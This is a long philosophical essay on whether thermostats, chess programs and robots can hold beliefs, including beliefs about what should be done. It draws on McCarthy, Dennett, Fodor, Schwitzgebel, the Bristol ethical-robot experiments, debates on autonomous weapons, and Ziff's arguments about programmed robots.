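The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's position refuted itself. In a story reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he later recalled asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy listed the same three beliefs. Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) argues that the study of the mind starts from facts such as the difference between people, who have beliefs, and thermostats, telephones and adding machines, which don't. A theory of mind is supposed to explain this difference, so it fails if it implies that a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our children do. Searle adds that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that nobody would look for these qualities in a thermostat. He also holds that any meaning a thermostat's states have comes from the people who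 use it.

McCarthy replied that he was not ascribing beliefs to machinery in general. Light switches and telephones have none, because we can describe what we know about them without mentioning beliefs. We sometimes need to mention beliefs to express what we know about a thermostat. An adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. The child can then predict, without learning about bimetallic strips, that the heating will go off even if the room is cold. The makers of an electric blanket similarly warned customers that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot.

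These examples show that talk of beliefs can be useful, but Searle could accept that and still call it a figure of speech. Its usefulness also depends on the audience, since a heating engineer doesn't need to hear about the thermostat's beliefs. McCarthy can answer that only the usefulness depends on the audience, and that ascribing the belief is legitimate whoever is listening. But this relies on his claim that the ascription expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. That is hard to accept if we think, as Schwitzgebel does, that part of what we learn when we ascribe a belief to a person is how she is likely to feel.

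Dennett had already addressed a similar doubt about chess computers in *Intentional Systems*. He thought our predictions would be the same whether we ascribed beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" to the computer. His answer in *True Believers* (1981) applies better to thermostats. He accepts there that a simple thermostat's connection to the world is too thin to make its states about heat in particular, since the same mechanism, attached differently, could control the level of water in a tank. But suppose we gradually improve the thermostat, so that it can see people shivering, respond when someone tells it that the room is cold, and order fuel. As it gains more connections with its surroundings, it suits fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about this house. Dennett thinks there is no moment in this process when it begins to have real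 representations. Its representations only become more demanding, and ours are far more demanding than the thermostat's.

This answers the charge that the theory has lost its subject, because the theory still explains how people differ from thermostats. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that they differ in kind. Searle's appeal to obvious facts is fair for thermostats, since most people are sure that thermostats have no beliefs. But people have no settled opinion about a robot that dodges crates, so we can't use the same appeal to decide whether it believes anything.

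### The chess program and its queen

Dennett's *A Cure for the Common Code*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), reviews Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, which argues that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like inner representations. Dennett objects by recounting a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The designer found this description useful for predicting the rival program's play, because an opponent could usually chase its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins discusses the same passage in *Inexplicit Information* (1986).

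A chess program might look a few moves ahead and score each position partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach. After both sides have advanced their king's pawns two squares, White's queen can reach four squares. If it moves to h5, it can reach thirteen. No other piece gains as much from a single move, so a program that gives enough weight to this count will bring its queen out early. The opponent can then bring out less valuable pieces that attack the queen and force it to retreat. These early queen moves are a side effect of the programmer's rule for counting squares.

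In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett explains why a chess program's opponent might prefer to talk about what the program thinks. She could in principle predict its moves from what he calls the physical stance, by tracing currents through its circuits, or from the design stance, by following its instructions. But even in 1971, the best programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. That leaves the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move given the program's goals and information. The same person might use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it, and the physical stance to repair it.

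The early queen move doesn't fit this method perfectly. It is usually bad chess, so an opponent who expected the program to make the best move would often be wrong. She can keep the assumption that the program is rational by ascribing to it a false belief about good play, or she can drop the assumption for the moment and say that the program has a design flaw. Either way, she can predict that the queen will come out. Ascribing the belief has an advantage only if it also lets her predict other things, for example that the program will avoid exchanging queens in the opening because it expects its own to be so useful there.

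The warehouse robot's pattern of dodging likewise supports attributing a "should" belief to it, even though no sentence in its code states that belief. Just as an opponent can exploit the chess program by chasing its queen around the board, someone with a crane could herd the robot across the warehouse by dangling a crate above it. If the designer's remark is literally true of the chess program, it is hard to see why we couldn't say that the robot thinks it should get out from under falling crates.

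But the worker said something much more general. "I should get my queen out early" covers little more than the pattern the designer had observed. "Harm should be avoided" also covers fires, insults and injuries to other people, and a robot that dodges crates may be indifferent to all of these. The two cases also involve different kinds of "should". The chess program's belief is about how to win, and it is false if early queen moves lose games. Dodging crates would be a mistake in a similar sense if the crates were empty cardboard and each dodge delayed an urgent delivery. It is less clear what would show that a robot was mistaken to think harm should be avoided. Finally, nobody intended the chess program to bring out its queen early, but the robot's designers did want it to avoid crates, and their intention could explain the robot's habit.

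### Tacit beliefs and side effects

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied that his theory never required the rule about the queen to be written down. Some programs consult such a rule when choosing a move, and those programs have to represent it. The program Dennett described apparently doesn't consult one, so the thought "Better get the queen out early" never occurs in it. It does have to represent positions on the board, because it chooses moves by operating on those representations. Fodor summarised his view as "No intentional causation without explicit representation". On this view, the early queen moves are a by-product of explicit representations of the board and of what counts as a good position.

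Fodor can therefore accept that the designer's remark is useful. He only has to deny that a belief about the queen caused any of the moves. His view implies that no belief about harm caused the warehouse robot's movement unless its planning used a general claim about harm at some step.

People tacitly believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, an example Dennett mentions in the same essay, because they can work it out from other things they believe about animals and clothes. The queen belief isn't tacit in this sense, because the chess program can't work out anything about early queen moves in general, however long it has. It may have no way to represent "early" or "should". An observer can infer the rule from the program's play, but that is something the observer has learned.

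McCarthy thought Dennett had ascribed too much to chess programs. He held that their beliefs are almost always about particular positions, and that many of their weaknesses arise because they believe almost no general propositions about chess. He also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. Believing it requires a way to represent sentences about sentences. A program may infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" without having any belief about the rule it applies. By the same reasoning, a robot could act in accordance with a principle about harm without believing it.

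This is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's account of the thermostat, where he says that the sentences we use to describe a machine's beliefs need not appear in it in any form. If so, the absence of a general sentence about queens shouldn't settle whether the chess program has a general belief. He could reply that the ascription fails his other tests, which require a program to combine the belief with its other beliefs and give it up when the evidence goes against it. The rival program presumably brought out its queen again in the next game, regardless of how the last one had gone.

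### Do beliefs have to be stored?

The argument has continued since the 1980s, mainly about human beings. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that psychology needs stored representations. They treat what somebody already believes as an experimental question. A person who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. They would also explain Juliet's divided behaviour by saying that she stores egalitarian and racist beliefs separately, and that different processes draw on each.

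Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's favourite kind of evidence is that people behave differently depending on how they represent a task. In a classic experiment, people sorted playing cards. Those told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer errors than those told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although in an ordinary pack these are the same cards. They explain the difference by the structure of what people believed about their task, since the second version contains negations, which take longer to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this restates the result without explaining it.

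The experiment suggests a way to study robots. One robot might check whether it is standing in a safe place, while another checks that it isn't standing in an unsafe one. They may end up in the same places but take different amounts of time to get there. That difference would be evidence about how each robot represents its task. It wouldn't show that either robot believed anything, because a program with no beliefs also runs more slowly if it has more steps.

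Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also raise the familiar worry that a disposition can't cause anything without an event. If dispositionalists answer that something underlying the disposition does the causing, they have to say what it is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that it can't be a particular kind of brain state, because researchers have found no general match between beliefs and areas of the brain. The obvious remaining candidate is a mental representation, which would make the theory representationalist. A dispositionalist could reply that different mechanisms may underlie the same belief in different creatures, so there was never any reason to expect a general match. The mechanisms would cause the movements, and the belief would be the pattern they support.

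Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that most beliefs have no characteristic pattern of behaviour. Socrates drank the hemlock although he believed that it would kill him. Believing that it is half past six in the morning makes one person jump out of bed and another go back to sleep. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any effect on what people do. Examples such as believing that there is beer in the fridge seem to support dispositionalism only because so many people want beer. How a person acts on a belief depends on everything else in her mind, so describing the belief by its usual effects is like defining the distance between two towns by how long it takes to travel between them.

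On their view, beliefs are stored information, which doesn't have to be in sentences. A taxi driver's knowledge of a city may be more like a map, and people have beliefs about what coffee smells like that they could never put into words. This makes it easier to credit a robot with beliefs about crates. A map of the warehouse that marks where the crate will land could count as a belief, provided the robot can use the same information for different purposes, such as dodging the crate or driving over to catch it.

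The same argument counts against saying that the chess program believes it should move its queen early. Moore and Botterill contrast beliefs with personality traits, such as greed or a short temper, which do show themselves in characteristic ways. They say that a man who "believes he is God's gift to women" has an attitude, not a belief. They would probably say the same about the program's tendency to move its queen early, which looks much more like a trait than a piece of information. If the robot's supposed belief about harm consists only in avoiding harm, it looks like a trait too.

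In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel accepts the comparison with personality traits, as he did in 2002 when he compared believing something to being hot-tempered. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous would normally refuse to wear them, but she might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor. Nobody could list all such dispositions in advance, but people who understand the belief can keep adding to the list. This partly answers Moore and Botterill, whose examples show that the list is long and depends on circumstances. They could reply that we know how to continue the list only because we know what information the believer has.

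Schwitzgebel's main argument is about why we care what people believe. We want to know what they will do, feel and conclude. If your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and another friend, Jordan, would act, think and feel in all the same ways but has a very different inner architecture, we could insist that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would then need a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and we would soon use that word most, particularly for new acquaintances whose architecture we didn't know. Schwitzgebel suggests that "believe" already means this, or should.

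He also thinks that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have described human belief, and that we need an account that could also apply to aliens and machines. Their theory distinguishes beliefs from other attitudes by the laws that govern how people acquire, store and change them. In one experiment they cite, people did a dull task and were then paid either one dollar or twenty to tell others that it was fun. Those paid one dollar later said they had liked the task more than those paid twenty did. The theory's explanation is that one dollar was too little to justify the lie and they were reluctant to think badly of themselves, so they came to believe that they had enjoyed the task. A robot is unlikely to change its mind for such a reason. If all the human laws were part of what makes something a belief, a robot that didn't protect its self-image in this way would have no beliefs. Representationalists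 can avoid this conclusion by keeping only the more general laws, such as those about inference, but they then have to say which laws matter and why.

On Schwitzgebel's own theory, a robot that feels nothing is at most a borderline believer, so he introduces the term belief* for having the right behavioural dispositions, along with any cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. His example is a nurse's assistant robot that fetches pills from a drawer. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot will still go to the drawer, tell people that the pills are there, and perhaps ask who moved them. It will be natural to say that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer, and Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon forget to distinguish belief* from belief.

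### What each side must say about the robot

If the warehouse robot only avoids falling crates, nobody in this dispute has a good reason to agree with the worker. Schwitzgebel would find the pattern too narrow even for a belief* that harm should be avoided. Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would find no representation of that claim, and McCarthy could explain the robot's behaviour without attributing that belief to it. They could still disagree about whether the robot believes a crate is about to land on it. McCarthy would readily say that it does, while the others would want more evidence.

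The disagreement about harm becomes clearer with more capable robots. Suppose one robot predicts the force of every possible collision, for itself and anyone nearby, and takes the route with the lowest total. It contains no general statement about harm. A second robot stores the sentence "harm should be avoided" and a list of things that cause harm, and works out from these that it should move. Their engineers have adjusted them until they behave alike in every situation that arises in the warehouse.

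Schwitzgebel has to treat the two robots alike if all their dispositions match. If the pattern of dispositions is broad enough, both have the belief*. Dennett would also treat them alike if the same interpretation predicts both equally well. For Fodor, and for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, only the second robot could have the belief that harm should be avoided, and the first has habits that resemble it. McCarthy's position is between these. He considers internal changes as well as behaviour when ascribing beliefs, and he admits that he would be embarrassed if his standard favoured some other set of beliefs for a program that reasons from sentences its designers had built in.

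However, the two robots differ in what they could learn. If someone tells the second robot that overheated batteries cause harm, it can add this to its list and start avoiding them at once. The first robot calculates only the force of collisions, so an engineer would have to change its program before it could do the same. A dispositionalist can count this readiness to learn as a disposition, and so agree with representationalists that only the second robot believes that harm should be avoided. Dispositionalists and representationalists would still disagree about two robots that behaved and learned in the same way if only one of them stored the sentence.

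## A robot built to keep people from harm: belief, goal or rule

In 2014, engineers in Bristol tested a real robot that had something in common with both these imaginary ones. It predicted and scored collisions and falls, and it also followed its designers' rule about putting a person's safety first. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes how it rescued other robots that stood in for people.

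### The rescue experiments

The robots were e-pucks, small machines on wheels, and they drove around an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The arena contained a square "hole", 60 centimetres across, that existed only in software. The team called the rescuer A, after Isaac Asimov, whose science fiction includes a law that forbids robots to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. Another robot, H, played the human. H drove straight ahead and steered away from anything close, but it could not detect the hole.

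A program that the team called a consequence engine guided A's movements. Every half second, it listed about thirty places A could go next. For each, it simulated the following ten seconds, assuming that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed. It scored the simulated outcomes for danger and passed the scored actions to A's controller, which chose among them. Then it started again from new tracking data, with no memory of the previous round. The simulations needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so they ran on a laptop connected to A by Wi-Fi.

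Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler case, in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole and the robot has four moves. A score of zero means safe, ten means fatal, and a slow collision scores four.

| The robot's next move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 |
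| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the team's rule, if the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it makes the move that is safest for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, although two other moves would have kept the robot perfectly safe. The rule gives the person absolute priority. If a fifth move had a danger score of ten for the robot and three for the person, the robot would choose it, destroying itself to lower the person's score by one point.

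When A was alone in the arena, it reached its goal without entering the hole. When H was there too, A started along the same route but left it once the simulation showed H reaching the hole. A drove close enough to set off H's obstacle avoidance, H turned away, and A went back to its route. A succeeded in every run of both trials, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

The team then added a second stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) reports that in 33 runs A rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. There was enough time to rescue one, but A sometimes set off towards H, turned towards H2, and reached neither. Chance played a large part in the better runs, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, and so the simulation sometimes showed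 one of them in danger slightly earlier than the other. The team could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but thought that such a rule should be chosen on ethical grounds and not by engineers.

### Reversing the score

Winfield's later experiments with Dieter Vanderelst used humanoid Nao robots. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) puts prediction and evaluation into separate modules. One module simulates the outcome of each action, and the other reduces the results to a single number. How it calculates this number determines which ethical rules the robot follows.

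Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how much depends on that calculation. There were two buttons on the floor, one correct and one incorrect, and only the blue robot had the information about which was which. A red robot played a person who heads for one of them at random. The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It predicted the person's destination from the direction in which she was moving, and it assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. It scored each predicted outcome with this formula, where *d* is her final distance in metres from the incorrect button:

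*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is close to 0 at the incorrect button, 0.5 at 25 centimetres away, and close to 1 at about 70 centimetres or more. The robot took the action with the highest score, provided the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

This example applies the real formula to invented numbers. Suppose the buttons are 1.5 metres apart and the person is walking towards the wrong one.

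| The robot's options | Predicted result for the person | Her distance from the incorrect button | Score | Score with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Reaches the incorrect button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | Turns round and reaches the correct button | 1.5 m | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Point to the incorrect button | Reaches the incorrect button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
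| Walk to the correct button | Reaches the incorrect button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the incorrect button and get there first | Stops short to avoid a collision | 0.5 m | 0.92 | −0.92 |

The robot points to the correct button, as the real one did. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code to put a minus sign in front of the person's score. The robot now directed her to the incorrect button when she was heading for the correct one, and did nothing when she was already heading for the incorrect one. In another version, they replaced the person's score with the robot's own. That robot walked to the correct button whatever she did, and sometimes got in her way.

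In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still recommended building ethical robots, with laws to prevent their misuse. In the published version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they doubted that it was wise to build ethical decision-making into driverless cars at all, because a robot whose ethics depend on a few rules is an easy target for hackers. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield says that he had thought two years earlier that the benefits outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure. More recent work on machines as moral agents, such as Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), focuses on language models and on systems that learn from rewards, whose tendencies nobody writes out line by line.

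### Predictions and preferences

The blue robot's predictions can be false, as when the person ignores its pointing. Robot A's prediction that H would travel in a straight line was always slightly wrong because real e-pucks drift. Robot A corrected it with new tracking data every half second. These predictions at least resemble beliefs, since they can be accurate or inaccurate and change with the evidence.

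The ranking of outcomes is different. The helpful robot and the one with the minus sign make the same predictions about a given situation but do opposite things, so the difference between them can't be in what they take to be true about buttons and people.

The difference is one of direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list includes butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake, and changing the list won't fix that. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing a word. The robot's predictions are like the detective's record. Its ranking is like the man's list, because when the person heads for the wrong button, the robot tries to change where she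 goes and leaves the ranking as it is.

Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), explained direction of fit in terms of dispositions. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to make it so. By this test, the ranking in robot A is a desire that H stay out of the hole, because it persists when A detects that H is heading there and makes A cross the arena.

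The theory in Smith's title, that a belief never moves anybody to act without a desire, goes back to David Hume. Robot A fits it well. If its ranking had given no weight to H, A would have continued towards its goal even after predicting that H was about to fall. A's lack of feeling does not count against calling the ranking a desire. According to Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, the popular Humean account identifies a desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, not by any feeling.

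All three versions of the blue robot pick the option with the highest score and differ only in how they calculate it. A defender of the belief reading could therefore say that they all want to do what is best but have different beliefs about what that is. The helpful robot believes it is good for the person to win, and the robot with the minus sign believes it is bad. This explains their behaviour as well as the Humean description does, and the code doesn't obviously support one over the other. But a belief about what is best can be mistaken, so if the score is such a belief, the robot should be able to respond to signs that it is wrong. Nothing that happens in the arena could lead the robot with the minus sign to correct its score.

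### Are human judgments about "should" beliefs?

It would be unfair to require a robot's normative beliefs to be beliefs in the ordinary sense if people's normative beliefs aren't. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the place where thought becomes practical, which is also what makes them puzzling. When a woman judges that she should visit her sick brother, she seems both to take something to be true and to be moved to go. If Hume is right that no belief moves anyone without a desire, it is hard to see how one judgment could do both.

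Some philosophers conclude that such judgments aren't beliefs. A. J. Ayer thought that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing a feeling about it, and Allan Gibbard thought that a person who makes a moral judgment is accepting norms. If they are right, robot A's ranking is the kind of state that could be a moral judgment, because it is closer to a desire than to a belief. The worker in the warehouse could then say "the robot believes that harm should be avoided" as loosely, and perhaps as correctly, as people say it about each other. But accepting a norm also involves applying it to other people, for example by objecting when they break it. If a third robot had pushed H into the hole, nothing in A would have counted as an objection.

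Others accept that moral judgments are beliefs but deny that they motivate anyone by themselves. The woman goes because she also cares about doing what she should, and somebody who didn't care could make the same judgment and stay at home. On this view, A's rescues are almost no evidence about its moral beliefs. A robot might rescue H without any belief about what should be done, and the robot with the minus sign might even believe that people should be helped without caring about it.

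John McDowell rejects Hume's picture. He thinks that a kind person's way of seeing a situation can move her to act without a separate desire. She doesn't first establish that her brother is lonely and then consult a preference about lonely people. If he is right about kind people, the blue robot differs from them, because a programmer can reverse what it pursues without changing how it represents the situation. McDowell's view therefore doesn't support calling the robot's ranking a belief.

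### States that report and command at once

In simpler machines, a belief and a goal may not be separate states. Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) argues that some representations describe how things are and direct what to do about it at the same time. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call tells them where the food is and also gets them to come. Millikan considers these states more primitive than beliefs and desires. A creature with only a belief about where food is must combine it with a desire before it can act, whereas the chick just runs. Humans use such representations too. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and giving an order.

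H is the clearest example in the Bristol arena. When something comes close on its left, a signal from its infrared sensors turns its wheels to the right. The signal carries the information that there is an obstacle on the left and also works as an instruction to turn right. It would be arbitrary to call it only a belief or only a desire. The same is true of a warehouse robot that has only a reflex.

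Robot A is a mixed case. The team assigned danger scores by hand in the example with four moves, but not in the trials. There, one quantity drew A towards its goal, and the team added a stronger one, which was zero until the simulation showed another robot in danger and then favoured moves towards that robot. This second quantity both registered danger and directed A to it, much as the hen's call both informs and directs her chicks. But the simulation also made separate predictions about where each robot would end up, and these could have served another purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield's one-line change shows that this is possible in practice for the blue robot.

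Millikan's account therefore suits simple harm-avoiders better than "belief" or "desire" does, but it gives the worker's view only a little support. If H's signal has content, it is something like "obstacle on the left, so turn right". Because that is partly a command, it is closer to a "should" than any prediction is. But it isn't about harm, or about what anyone other than H should do.

### Doubt, revision and inference

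A robot that runs Winfield's rule consults it before it moves, whereas the chess program brought its queen out early without having a rule for doing so. Using a rule is not the same as believing it, as McCarthy said of programs and the laws of logic, though a representationalist might take the robot's rule to be the belief she was looking for. To find out whether the robot also believes something, we can ask whether the ranking does what people's beliefs about what should be done normally do.

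People can doubt such beliefs. A man who has always thought that promises should be kept may begin to wonder when keeping one would hurt a friend. Robot A's hesitation between H and H2 looks a little like this, and Winfield first wrote that A "changes its mind". When a reader objected that there was no mind to be made up, he agreed that he had been too anthropomorphic and said that A changes its decision. A hesitated because it had two nearly equal scores and no memory of having already set off, not because it doubted that harm should be avoided. An engineer could build something closer to doubt by giving a robot several rankings and a degree of confidence in each, but A had just one ranking and no measure of confidence in it.

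People also revise these beliefs for reasons. Someone who thinks that children should never be left alone may change her view after seeing how well her neighbour's children manage. The blue robot's ranking changed from helpful to harmful because a researcher edited a line of code. The researcher had a reason for the edit, but the robot didn't weigh anything. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots, which will sometimes make mistakes, should be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. A robot that changed its ranking when someone explained why its conduct was wrong, and kept it when the criticism was unfounded, would come much closer to revising a belief for reasons than the Bristol robots do.

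Finally, people use normative beliefs as premises. From "harm should be avoided" and "this hole is dangerous", a person may conclude that somebody should put a fence round it, or that whoever dug it was careless. Robot A can only rank places it might drive to. Semler discusses a related requirement for having concepts, the generality constraint. Somebody who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. If A had the concept of what should be avoided, it should be able to apply that concept to fences, H's conduct and its own past failures. Semler adds that having moral concepts plausibly requires being able to tell moral norms from conventions, and nothing in A could mark that difference.

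These tests may seem too strict. Some people could never be argued out of their conviction that torture is wrong, and we still say that they believe it. Also, not every principle a person reasons with can be one of her premises. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a tortoise who accepts "if P then Q" and "P" but refuses to conclude "Q" until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. When Achilles does so, the tortoise demands another premise, and so on without end. At some point, a reasoner has to follow a rule without first consulting a belief that she should. Perhaps robot A follows "keep people from harm" in this way.

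That would be a fair defence of saying that A follows a rule, but a poor one of saying that A has the belief. The person who can't doubt that torture is wrong still draws conclusions from that belief. She votes against politicians who permit torture and is appalled to learn that her country once practised it. The ranking in A has only one function, and "goal" or "rule" describes it without implying the other functions of a belief.

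### Acting for a reason

If A had been driving to its goal with the consequence engine switched off and had happened to get in H's way, H would have turned and missed the hole, just as after a rescue. A's movement would have been in accordance with a good reason to be in H's path, but A wouldn't have moved for that reason. Immanuel Kant's human example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business.

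Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which it acts. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping explains his absence, but it isn't a consideration he acted on. He does act on it if he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping. There are always reasons why a robot moved, but Sandis asks whether a robot can ever act in light of something it takes to count in favour of moving.

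In the actual trials, A left its route when the simulation showed H reaching the hole but not when A was alone, so it was more than an accidental rescuer. According to Semler's description of the standard theory of action, what a person does is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. If A's prediction was a belief and its ranking was a desire, A rescued H for a reason, namely that H was about to fall in. This explanation does not include a belief that harm should be avoided.

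A normative belief often plays no part in explaining what people do, either. A passer-by who pulls a child out of the road may be thinking only of the car. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck still deserves moral credit because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being. If she is right, someone can do the right thing for the right reason without believing that it is right, so we can't infer a normative belief from a rescue even when the rescuer is human.

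Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines can't act for the right reasons. According to Simpson's summary in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), they hold that it would be wrong to deploy such weapons even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, because the weapons couldn't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare the weapon with a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by moral considerations. They also imagine a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. Many people would object to sending either soldier into battle, however reliable he was.

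Acting for a reason requires taking something to be a reason. On one account, this means having an attitude like a belief that it counts in favour of the act. On another, it means that it strikes one as important when one thinks about the act. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser add the premise that artificial intelligence can't have either attitude. They accept that their objection could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

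Their other argument is what *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) calls the anti-codifiability objection. A weapon would have to be programmed to reproduce human moral judgment, which they think can't be written down as a set of rules. The failed rescues are at most a small illustration of this. The team's rule gave no guidance when H and H2 were in equal danger, but the team left that gap deliberately, and "go to whichever is nearer and don't turn back" would have filled much of it. The team also didn't claim to have captured moral judgment. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* quotes a more modest assessment, that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered.

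Some critics of the argument about reasons accept that machines can't act for the right reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) points out that such machines can't act for the wrong reasons either, and argues that this makes them preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. This reply concerns whom to send to war and doesn't dispute the claim about machines.

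*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that the argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. One way to challenge the argument is to ask whether the weapon really makes decisions. If it doesn't, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and deployed it, as with a landmine, and those people may have good reasons. If it does, we need an explanation of how it could decide whom to shoot without taking anything as a reason to shoot. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser might answer that a machine can select a target in a way nobody foresaw without deciding in the sense that a soldier does. That seems plausible for a machine as simple as robot A but is harder to accept for every possible machine.

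The most direct reply challenges the premise that machines can't have attitudes like beliefs. Semler argues that the most popular theories of belief don't require consciousness, and that desires and intentions don't either. Schwitzgebel's theory is an exception because it treats feelings as part of belief. If Semler is right about the other theories, a robot without feelings could in principle act for moral reasons. In her thesis, however, she concludes that existing AI systems lack mental states on both interpretationist and representationalist views, and that they aren't responsive to moral reasons.

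Robot A is very different from the robot she imagines. Its ranking makes H's danger count in favour of moving, but A has no attitude towards that fact. Arpaly holds that a person doesn't need that attitude, provided she is responding to what really matters in the situation. But if acting for a reason involves taking it to be a reason, the attitude is essential, and the only people in the laboratory who had it were the engineers who wrote the ranking.

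## The programmed robot: does the designer explain what it does?

If the engineers in Bristol were the only ones who took H's danger as a reason to act, their intentions may also explain everything that robot A did. Paul Ziff defended a view like this in *The Feelings of Robots* (1959). His robots could look, move and talk like people, as long as they were undoubtedly machines. He argued that they could not feel anything, and that their actions depended mainly on how people had programmed them.

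### Ziff's two arguments

One of Ziff's arguments is that anyone who says "the robot feels tired", and means it literally, contradicts himself. From "she feels tired" we can infer that she is a living creature, but from "the robot" we can infer that the speaker means a mechanism, and mechanisms aren't alive. Ziff made similar claims about actions, saying that robots may calculate but don't literally reason, and that they may voice apologies without making any.

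Long (2010), in *Why Life Is Necessary for Mind*, defends a version of Ziff's conclusion and emphasises that Ziff's claim is about what words mean. On this view, nobody would have to examine a robot to find out whether it was tired, just as nobody has to interview bachelors to find out whether they are married. Okamoto (2018) points out in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* that Ziff's argument doesn't depend on any particular technology, so progress in robotics since 1959 does not by itself refute it.

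Ziff's other argument is about programming, and it has three steps:

1. People can program a robot to act in any way they like in any situation. One robot could act like a tired man after lifting a feather, while another never did so, however much it lifted.
2. Hard work tires people whether or not anybody wants it to. What makes a robot act tired depends on the whim of its maker.
3. A robot that acts tired therefore tells us nothing about how it feels. The only psychological truths to be found here are about the people who made it.

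The same reasoning applies to the warehouse. Engineers could have built a robot that fled from falling feathers and stood still under falling crates. On Ziff's view, the worker can infer from the robot's dodge that somebody wanted the robot to survive, but can't infer anything about what the robot believes.

The step to the conclusion is weak. The fact that a maker could have built a different robot doesn't show that this one has no mental states. Parents can bring up a child to fear dogs or to like them, and the child's fear is still her own. The robot that acts exhausted after lifting a feather does show that a single display is poor evidence, but it would fail the test of breadth, because it then carries a piano upstairs at full speed. Ziff could answer that a maker can program a robot to pass any such test, but his argument would then depend on the assumption that whatever a maker has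 arranged in advance belongs to the maker alone.

### Adam, Eve and the Analytical Engine

Ziff's paper appeared in the January issue of *Analysis*, and the April issue carried two short replies, J. J. C. Smart's *Professor Ziff on Robots* and Ninian Smart's *Robots Incorporated*. J. J. C. Smart asked readers to pretend that Genesis was literally true. Adam and Eve would then be artefacts that God had made, and a determinist might even say that God had programmed them. J. J. C. Smart also mentioned John von Neumann's work on machines that could copy themselves, which makes it harder to deny that a mechanism could be alive.

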